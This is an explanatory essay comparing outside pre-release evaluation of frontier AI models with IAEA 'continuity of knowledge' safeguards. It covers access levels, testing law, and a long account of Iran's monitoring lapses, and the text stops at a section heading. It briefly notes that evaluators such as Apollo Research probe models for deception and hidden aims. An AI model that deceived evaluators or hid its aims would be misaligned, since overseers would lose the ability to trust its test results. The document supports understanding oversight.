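# Continuity of knowledge when independent evaluators lose access to frontier AI models

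## How outsiders inspect AI models and nuclear material

Continuity of knowledge is a term from nuclear inspection. Inspectors have it when they can account for an item, such as a cylinder of uranium, without a break since they last verified it. They rely on records, repeat visits, and the seals and cameras that cover the time between visits. If they lose access to a site, they may not be able to establish later what happened to the item while they were away.

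Like nuclear inspectors, outside evaluators of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, depend on access. They test models that companies own, mostly on terms the companies set, and they can lose that access. The literature on AI evaluation does not appear to use the nuclear term "continuity of knowledge", so the parallel between the two fields is an inference, and it is closer in some respects than in others.

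### The evaluators and what they test

Four organisations do much of the outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". The centre is now CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks. The other two organisations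 are private. METR, in Berkeley, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception and hidden aims.

The model that evaluators test is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Two checkpoints of the same named model can behave differently, and training often continues after outsiders have received their copy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model may change so much in the last weeks before release that the evaluators' version is no longer a good guide to the released one.

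A model's behaviour depends on its configuration as well as its weights. The configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation), the tools the model can use, the filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and settings such as how much the model reasons before it replies. If a model fails to answer a question about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or the system prompt may forbid the answer. An evaluator who cannot see the prompt may be unable to tell which. Configuration also includes scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a long task in steps. Better scaffolding can raise a model's scores substantially without any change to the weights.

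Most outside testing of new models is meant to take place in the weeks before public release, and is called pre-release or pre-deployment testing. Evaluators run automated question sets, give the model multi-step tasks such as breaking into a practice computer system, and have specialists try to get dangerous help from it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published under its earlier name, describes an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" and not a certificate of safety. The institute would ideally test again whenever a developer adds tools, fine-tunes the model (trains it further) or increases the amount of text it can take in. It would also test again when outsiders discover new ways to get more out of an existing system, because a result can then go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

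Companies also use their own models for coding and research, often before the public sees them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits to cover this use, known as internal deployment, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a public product. An evaluator who gets access a week before launch has seen none of this earlier use and depends on whatever records the company kept and is willing to share.

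### Three levels of access

How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives. With black-box access, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access also reveals some internal information, commonly log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If a model gives a particular reply once in a thousand times, an evaluator who can only read answers may have to ask thousands of times to see it. Log-probabilities let the evaluator estimate that rate from far fewer tries. White-box access extends to the model's internal activity as it runs and to gradients, which show how changing the weights would change the output.

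In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels that combine these depths of access with the information and time an evaluator also needs. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, versions that lack refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and the option to switch filters off | Minimal: system prompt, tools, topics kept out of the training data, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
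| Access Level 2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Substantial: adds run-time settings and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| Access Level 3 | White-box: adds internal activity, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal of the evaluator's choice, and direct tests of the filters | Comprehensive: adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the design of the scaffolding | More than 20 business days |

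The first level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, the second a clear jump in capability, and the third a model whose release depends on the test results. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three phrases in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access and allows for best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The match is their own interpretation. They worked from public information and say that the code allows other interpretations.

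Even Access Level 1 gives evaluators more than a paying customer gets. A customer cannot turn off the filters or query a version of the model that was never trained to refuse requests. In practice, evaluators have often had less than Level 1 access, mostly because they had too little time. The evaluation periods in the paper range from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The longest period is an aspiration, since no company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so their testing fell short of Level 1 on time alone.

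A week of access is enough for an evaluator to notice an alarming result, but probably not to investigate it. The AI Security Institute sorts its testing into tiers. The lightest is automated and takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. Tests with manual effort take another one to two weeks, and the deepest, which use full expert teams and sometimes trials with human volunteers, take several weeks. The institute has low confidence that the lightest tier finds the most a model can do.

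Companies have reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a dishonest or careless evaluator with white-box access might recover part of the weights. Staff also have to set up and supervise the access, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues think these problems are manageable, since evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They judge the second level of access to be feasible today. By their account, no outside evaluator had piloted the third level, white-box access, on a closed model as of early 2026, so the case for it rests on research with models whose weights anyone can download.

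### What the law requires

Most of this access has been voluntary. Brundage and colleagues describe custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees and that let developers influence a test's timing, scope and publication. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading developers, similarly says that companies bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the choice with the company.

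In the United States, the federal government also tests models by agreement with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced pre-release testing of models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, which were renegotiated. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), every major American developer was taking part by May 2026, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

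Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) added a second voluntary route. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. This period is a maximum, whereas the European code's 20 business days (about four weeks) is a minimum. The order also states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit. It is hard to say how the scheme works in practice, because the White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, with the text still unpublished, Conner called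 it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Binding duties have come from the states, and they concern audits and disclosure more than access to models. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to describe third-party evaluations in their transparency reports, if they have had any, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. According to CIO Dive, one California law from September 2026 sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems, and another from the same month creates a public register of auditors with standards for their independence.

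In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Auditors must receive all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, according to WSGR Data Advisor. But they assess the company against its own safety framework, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out. An auditor might well check compliance from documents and interviews alone, and nothing in the published accounts of the law suggests a right to test a model before release.

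The European Union comes closest to giving outside evaluators a standing right of access. Its code of practice is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, and signatories commit to allowing 20 business days for most evaluations. Article 92 of the Act also lets the European Commission request access to a model for its own evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out. This power covers particular cases and does not give METR or Apollo Research such a right.

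### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have much firmer rights than AI evaluators because of the material they inspect. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. A country that has enriched uranium to 20 per cent has already done most of the work of reaching 90. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To use it, a country must separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

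The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb with roughly those amounts or more.

Safeguards are the inspections, records and devices the agency uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Their main legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Countries that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed accept inspection only at facilities they offer. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, but have agreements covering particular sites or items.

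Under a comprehensive agreement, the state first declares how much nuclear material it has, where the material is and how its facilities are laid out, and it reports later changes. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the facility's books and with the material itself, which they count, weigh, sample and measure for radiation. The amount present at the last check, plus what has arrived and minus what has left, should equal the amount there now, within measurement error.

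The weakness of this method is that it can miss material a state never declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at sites they had been visiting for years, even though the material it had declared largely checked out. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model text for an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it also reports on uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and research that involves no nuclear material, and it admits inspectors to more places, often on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to look for traces of undeclared material. Adoption is voluntary, but the protocol binds a state once it is in force there. It lets the agency look into whether a state declared everything it should have (completeness), as well as whether what it declared is accurate (correctness).

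An AI evaluator seldom has a declaration, meaning a list of every model, checkpoint and internal use that the developer must keep up to date. Confirming that such a list is complete is even further off. Brundage and colleagues describe a highest grade of audit at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, and they say that it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. On paper, a nuclear inspector is in a much stronger position. But a treaty right does not get an inspector into a site that a government has decided to keep closed, and an inspector who is shut out has the same problem as an evaluator who loses access. Both have only past observations of something that may have changed since.

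## What continuity of knowledge means in nuclear safeguards

Inspectors can still rely on a past observation as long as they can show that nothing has changed since, or can account for whatever did. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses the term "continuity of knowledge" to define several others, though it has no separate entry for it. Containment, for example, means the walls, containers and other structures that maintain continuity of knowledge by "preventing undetected access to, or movement of, the items". Surveillance means information that inspectors or recording devices collect for the same purpose. A seal preserves knowledge of an item's "identity and integrity".

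Together these entries specify that the unbroken evidence has to cover both where an item has been and whether anyone has opened it. An article from Georgia Tech calls this "a chain of verification over time". An operator can ship a cylinder of uranium or feed it into a plant without breaking continuity if inspectors can follow the change.

Continuity of knowledge is different from access. An inspector who returns to a store after two years has access, but may not know whether the drums there are the same ones as before. The IAEA can also maintain continuity of knowledge while no inspectors are on site. For example, refuelling a reactor can take weeks, and the agency records the work with cameras and radiation detectors so that inspectors don't have to watch it.

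Transparency is not enough either, because a government may publish its production figures and answer every question, but inspectors still need evidence that the answers are true. A successful inspection provides evidence for only one day. If two successful inspections are six months apart, with no seals, cameras or trustworthy records in between, the agency knows only what was there on those two dates.

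### How inspectors keep it

Suppose a plant fills a steel cylinder with highly enriched uranium. The operator lists the cylinder's number, weight and enrichment. Inspectors check the number, weigh the cylinder and measure its gamma rays to estimate the enrichment. For a more exact figure, they send a sample to a laboratory, where the relative uncertainty is typically 0.1 to 1 per cent, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They need that precision to catch someone who takes a little from each of many containers.

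The inspectors then seal the cylinder. A safeguards seal is meant to show whether someone has opened the container, not to keep them out, and a person with the right tool can usually break it. Some seals are loops of wire with a unique number and markings, which inspectors may take back to headquarters in Vienna for examination. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a fibre-optic loop and logs every opening. With either type, inspectors must examine the seal, the way it is attached, and the container, because someone could cut a hole in the back of the container and leave the seal intact.

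Cameras and radiation detectors cover the room and its exits. At one count, the IAEA had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place around the world. If the state agrees, the equipment sends its data and regular reports on its own condition straight to the agency, so staff can notice a dead camera before months have passed. The equipment also authenticates its data so the agency can confirm that a recording is genuine and came from that device.

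On their next visit, inspectors check the seal and compare the footage with what the operator declared. If the operator reported moving two cylinders on a certain day, the footage from that day should show them leaving. If everything agrees, the inspectors carry the old measurement forward. They add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and don't need to measure the sealed cylinder again.

Many nuclear reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, so an annual inventory check may fall when the core is closed and nobody can see the fuel. If the core has stayed under seal since the previous check, the IAEA accepts a list of its contents derived from the last loading. Inspectors verify the fuel itself when the operator next opens the core. Until then, the agency's figure for that fuel depends on an earlier measurement and the seal.

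### When a seal or camera fails

Seals break by accident, operators sometimes have to cut one in an emergency, and cameras lose power. The agency expects to hear about such failures by the fastest means available. It does not assume that a broken seal means stolen uranium, but inspectors have to measure again because the intact seal was what supported the claim that the last measurement was still good.

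If the cylinder still has the right weight and enrichment, inspectors can normally conclude that its uranium has not gone into a weapon, even though the new measurement can't show that nobody opened the cylinder. However, a state could borrow uranium from another facility to replace what is missing during an inspection, which the IAEA lists among the known methods of concealment. The IAEA can inspect several facilities at the same time to make this harder.

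Some nuclear material is difficult to remeasure. When the agency balances its nuclear material accounts, the expected uncertainty is about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25 per cent at a separate waste store. Remeasuring waste would therefore leave considerable uncertainty about how much material is there. Remeasuring spent fuel may not even be practical once an operator has welded it into a canister and buried it. In such cases the agency normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together, so that if one fails it does not have to verify everything again. It also has a system that can notify an operator when all the required data have arrived and match the declarations, before an irreversible step such as welding.

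Inspectors can also seal material they have not yet measured, to "freeze" it until they can. The seal does not show what is in the container, but if it is intact when they return, it is evidence that the contents have not changed in the meantime.

### What it can and cannot detect

Continuity of knowledge mostly helps inspectors judge whether a state's declaration is correct. It does less to show that the declaration is complete, because inspectors can only seal and watch things they know about. A state could keep the seals intact on every declared cylinder while running an undeclared plant.

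The IAEA has called continuity of knowledge "the ultimate assurance" that material stays in peaceful use, which seems too strong. The agency acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible. It draws its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, only where the Additional Protocol is in force, and only after weighing all the relevant information it has about the state, including information from seals and cameras.

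Inspectors also need to know how much material must be missing before the loss matters. The agency measures this in significant quantities. For highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more), one significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which corresponds to about 42 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent enrichment. The significant quantity allows for losses in manufacturing and differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

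Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should notice a diversion. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA tied detection time to the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. It estimated that this conversion would take 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium in metal form, 1 to 3 weeks for its oxide and other pure compounds, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

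For highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, the usual goal is one month. The agency now adapts its inspections to each state, so the month is a planning figure and inspectors may visit some sites more or less often. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) described the agency's check on Iran's highly enriched uranium as "overdue" after two and a half months without access.

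### A worked example

In an invented case, inspectors have verified a stock of highly enriched uranium that contains 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and the plant that produces it can add at most 9 kilograms a month. The inspectors then lose all access for six months. The plant could have added up to 54 kilograms in that time, so the stock could now contain as much as 154 kilograms. It could contain far less, because the plant may have stood idle or someone may have removed material.

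After one month, the inspectors have missed the usual timeliness goal for the original 100 kilograms, which amount to four significant quantities. By the end of the third month, new production could have reached 27 kilograms, enough for a fifth significant quantity.

The inspectors return and measure 120 kilograms. For the books to balance, the amounts must satisfy:

100 + made − removed = 120

The amount made must therefore exceed the amount removed by 20 kilograms. That is one equation with two unknowns, and many histories satisfy it.

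| Made during the gap (kg) | Removed during the gap (kg) | Stock on return (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 120 |
| 40 | 20 | 120 |
| 54 | 34 | 120 |

The measured stock of 120 kilograms is 34 kilograms below the maximum of 154, a difference larger than a significant quantity. Either the plant never made the missing material, someone removed it, or some of each, and the inspectors can't determine which from the measurement. Better instruments would not help, since the uncertainty of 0.2 per cent on 120 kilograms is only about a quarter of a kilogram. The inspectors need a reliable figure for production or removals, which they don't have.

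The state may offer one. If its records show that the plant made 20 kilograms and shipped nothing, the books balance exactly. But a state that had removed 34 kilograms could write the same records. The IAEA lists understating production as another method of concealment. The records become useful evidence if inspectors can check them against something the state could not easily alter.

Even the figure of 34 kilograms depends on the assumption that the plant could not make more than 9 kilograms a month. If the state added centrifuges while the inspectors were away, the plant could have made more, and more uranium might be missing. To work out the most that could be missing, inspectors also need to know what happened to the centrifuges.

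The measurement of 120 kilograms gives the inspectors a new baseline, a verified starting point for judging later changes. If they seal the stock, restore the cameras and stay, they can say a month later that it should be no more than 129 kilograms, and they can catch a new diversion as well as they could before the gap. But no number of later measurements will settle the question of the 34 kilograms, because each one shows only how much material is there that day, not what happened during the gap.

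### Knowledge delayed, replaced or lost

How serious a gap is depends on what survives it. The labels "delayed", "replaced" and "lost", which are not official IAEA terms, distinguish cases that "loss of continuity" groups together.

Knowledge is delayed when the evidence exists but inspectors can't get it until later. For example, a camera may stop transmitting but keep recording to its own memory. Once the agency retrieves the recording and confirms that it is genuine and has no gaps, it can review the missing period. In the worked example, complete footage of the plant's exits could show whether any cylinders left. But if inspectors learn in December about a removal in June, it is too late for them to raise a timely alarm.

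Inspectors replace lost knowledge when the old chain has broken but they can establish a new baseline, as with the 120 kilograms. This works for uranium because it is a physical stock that inspectors can find, count and weigh, provided the state shows them all of it. This approach works less well when they don't know where to look.

Knowledge is lost when no surviving trace could show what happened. If nobody recorded what left the plant and the production logs are gone or worthless, the history of the 34 kilograms may be lost for good, even though the stock is under seal again. Inspectors should be slow to conclude this, because physical traces sometimes let them reconstruct part of what happened unobserved.

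A single interruption can have more than one of these effects. In its September 2025 report on Iran, the IAEA said that its loss of continuity of knowledge over the uranium stocks "urgently needs to be addressed", but that it would not be able to restore the knowledge it had lost about centrifuge production and some other items. Inspectors can weigh uranium again if they can find it, but they cannot work out how many centrifuges a workshop made while production was unmonitored by counting the ones they are shown.

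Delayed knowledge can also be lost. A camera's memory may fill up, or the state may destroy the recordings instead of handing them over. During the gap, inspectors often can't tell whether this has happened, because they can't check that the camera is still running.

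## Iran: how monitoring lapsed in stages

Until February 2021, the IAEA monitored Iran's nuclear programme under two sets of rules. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, gave inspectors access to its declared nuclear material and facilities. In 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The deal also let the agency monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, a plant that produced heavy water, and supplies of uranium ore concentrate. Under the deal, Iran also applied the Additional Protocol and got relief from sanctions in return.

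In 2021 and 2022, Iran ended the extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal, but inspectors kept measuring its enriched uranium. They lost track of the uranium only in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed the plants that produced it.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law to end the extra monitoring unless sanctions relief came within two months, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether. Iranian officials argued that the deal allowed them to cut back their commitments once another party had broken its own.

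### Recordings that Iran kept

Two days before the cut-off, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, agreed a temporary arrangement in Tehran. For up to three months, the agency's cameras and other devices would keep running at certain sites, but Iran would hold the data. Iranian officials said they would hand it over if the United States lifted its sanctions and delete it if not.

The arrangement was meant to let the agency reconstruct the missing period later. For example, inspectors had a figure from February 2021 for Iran's rotors, the tubes that spin inside centrifuges. Once they had authenticated the footage from a rotor workshop, they could count the rotors made there and compare the count with Iran's own production figures. They could then add the new rotors to the old figure and check whether the total matched what Iran could show them.

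This would work only if Iran handed over everything and the cameras ran without interruption until inspectors regained access. If the cameras stopped earlier, there would be no record of the period just before the inspectors returned.

Iran extended the arrangement by a month, to 24 June 2021, and did not formally renew it when it expired. The devices still needed servicing, and their storage was limited. In September 2021 the two sides agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under joint seals. The seals could not stop Iran from destroying the recordings or refusing to release them.

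Each extension preserved the evidence a little longer and made the agency more dependent on it. In May 2021 inspectors needed the recordings to account for three months of production, and a year later they needed them to account for fifteen.

### The gap at Karaj

In June 2021, saboteurs attacked a workshop that made centrifuge parts in Karaj, a city west of Tehran. Iran blamed Israel. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and damaged another, and Iran then removed all four.

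The agency wanted to install new cameras under the September arrangement. Iran refused because its investigators were still looking into the attack and it believed the arrangement did not cover Karaj. Some Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs had used the cameras, but the agency rejected this. The two sides settled the matter in December 2021, and the agency put cameras back. When Iran produced the old cameras for examination, the recordings from the destroyed camera were missing.

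For about six months, nothing recorded what the Karaj workshop made. Even if Iran had later released every other recording, the agency would have had to estimate the workshop's output for that period. It could have calculated a maximum from the number of machines and how fast they ran, but only if it knew that Iran had not added machines or moved some elsewhere.

Iran had some reason to be wary, since someone had just attacked a site it had opened to foreign monitoring. But its refusal also removed the evidence that could have shown whether it had stockpiled parts during those months.

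### What the removal of cameras ended

In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other devices, including the monitors that measured enrichment levels continuously. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that the removal had broken its continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It said this knowledge "will not be possible to restore".

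While the cameras ran, the agency could still hope to calculate an up-to-date total by adding recorded production to its last verified figure. After June 2022, the total also included unrecorded production, which the agency would still be missing even if Iran released all the earlier footage.

The difficulty is not quite the same for each item, and the explanations that follow are partly inference.

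Centrifuges and their parts, such as rotors and bellows (the thin, flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor), contain no nuclear material until someone uses them. They therefore give off no radiation that inspectors could search for, and ordinary nuclear accounts don't list them. Before the 2025 attacks, inspectors knew of 125 full-sized cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, with more than 20,000 machines in total. Iran had at least that many, but the count doesn't include machines in storage. Even Iran's purchases of raw material would give only a rough estimate of how many working centrifuges it had, because centrifuges break and need replacing.

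Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and is useful in reactors that run on natural uranium and can also produce plutonium. The agency last verified production in February 2021 and judged from satellite images that the plant was still operating until the attacks of June 2025. The images could not show how many tonnes the plant had made. Without that total, inspectors could measure the tanks that Iran showed them but would not know how much heavy water had gone elsewhere.

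Mills process mined ore into uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake. Full safeguards accounting normally starts later, once the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The deal had let inspectors follow the uranium from an earlier stage. Without that monitoring, Iran could have set some concentrate aside before it entered the accounts, and measuring what remains would not reveal this.

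For almost sixteen months, monitoring equipment kept recording, but the agency could not retrieve the data. If diplomats had revived the deal in that time, inspectors could have recovered most of the missing history, though not the gap at Karaj. But Iran held the recordings and could decide whether the agency ever saw them and when the recording stopped. An AI company that logged its own models' activity and kept the logs would have the same advantage over an outside evaluator.

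In the February 2021 cut-off, Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older rule required this only about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so the IAEA lost an early warning of new facilities. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026), Iran had no right to suspend the rule unilaterally and is the only state not applying it among those with significant nuclear activities under a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

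### The loss of the uranium in June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because Iran had not cooperated fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June.

The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, for safety reasons and with Iran's agreement, and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. So the war caused the interruption, not an Iranian refusal, but Iran then prolonged it. Its parliament passed a law suspending cooperation, which President Pezeshkian signed on 2 July. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. On the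 first day of the war, Grossi had reminded the board of a resolution that calls any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law, but this evidently fell short of the condemnation Iran wanted.

This gap began from a recent baseline, unlike the one in centrifuge production. Inspectors had visited the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. The agency used those visits, Iran's declarations and the plants' past output to estimate the stock of enriched uranium on the day the war began.

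| Enrichment (up to) | Estimated stock on 13 June 2025, as uranium hexafluoride (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 |
| 20% | 184.1 |
| 60% | 440.9 |

Uranium hexafluoride is the compound that centrifuges enrich. Iran had another 834.4 kilograms of enriched uranium in other forms, such as fuel.

The 60 per cent material matters most because it is a short step from weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, so only the other 8 kilograms are estimated. The total is about ten and a half significant quantities. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Grossi said that Iran could build as many as ten bombs with this material if it chose to, but that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

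Nobody outside Iran seems to know where all of this uranium is now. On 13 June 2025, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer from a safeguarded site. Iran has not reported on the material at the bombed sites since. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the 60 per cent stock likely survived the strikes.

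Some of the stock had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance, and it asked to check the uranium inside. Iran could have been removing cylinders, clearing rubble or strengthening the entrance. The agency also says it can't confirm the purpose of activity at Natanz and Fordow without entering the sites.

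The agency usually aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, and by the end of July 2025 it was telling Iran that the check was overdue. By the middle of November 2026, seventeen months had passed since the last check.

### A partial return, then a second war

Inspectors regained some access for a time. They returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August 2025, and on 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The agreement covered all declared facilities and material, including the bombed sites, and Iran agreed to report on those sites.

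The Cairo agreement lasted about ten weeks. Later in September the UN Security Council's old sanctions resolutions came back into effect, though Iran regards their return as legally void. By mid-November Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. On 20 November the IAEA's board called for reports on Iran's stockpile and its compliance with the resolutions, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day.

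Inspectors still visited undamaged sites for a while. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the agency counted 13 of them as unaffected by the 2025 attacks. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 at least once, except for a power plant in early construction that holds no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the bombed sites.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the day after the agency finished its report on that progress, and inspectors stopped work once more. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), records one inspection since then, at Bushehr on 1–3 June. Iran had provided no information about any other facility.

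The June report shows that the agency could verify less than it could in February. In February it could not verify the size of the uranium stockpile "at the affected facilities", and by June it could not verify the size of the stockpile at all. In February it could also say that, as of late December, nobody was reprocessing spent fuel at two sites it had visited in Tehran, but by June it could no longer confirm this.

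The IAEA board's resolution of June 2026 noted that the agency had been unable to reach a conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared. The agency therefore could not complete the basic check of whether Iran's declarations were correct, which comes before the harder question of whether Iran has declared everything.

As of the September report, the agency had still received no information on any declared facility and had visited none since June, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. On 9 September the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted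 against the move and both have vetoes in the council.

Inspectors visited Bushehr again on 12–15 September. Grossi told the board in November that Bushehr was the only site they inspected that quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In its latest report, which it sent confidentially to member states on 13 November 2026, the agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return.

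### Why Iran refuses, and how the agency answers

Iran mainly argues that normal inspections can't take place while other countries are attacking or threatening the sites. In February 2026 it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under those conditions. Grossi replied on 3 February that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". Iran was attacked less than four weeks later, so the danger was real, whether or not it legally excused Iran from inspections.

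In November Iran cited further threats from President Trump against its nuclear facilities and said talks on monitoring could not go ahead until the "root causes" had been dealt with. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the board that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

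The agency replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. The four Western governments add that, according to the agency, no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents inspectors from entering the bombed sites. Najafi had told the board in September that safe access was "materially impossible".

The agency has asked Iran repeatedly since the summer of 2025 for a written account of its uranium. Iran could send one without letting anyone into a tunnel, so the danger on the ground doesn't fully explain why it hasn't. It may be withholding the account because an accurate report would say where the surviving uranium is and could serve as a target list if it leaked. In its November letter, Iran objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and stressed that the agency must keep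 what it learns confidential. The risk of a leak seems a more serious objection to filing a report than the physical risk to inspectors, though it would apply just as well to a state that was hiding a diversion.

Iran is also using inspectors' access to bargain. Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification, but the Arms Control Association reports that he made it part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Grossi said in November that Tehran now ties the inspectors' return to a broader deal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026).

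### A plant with no baseline

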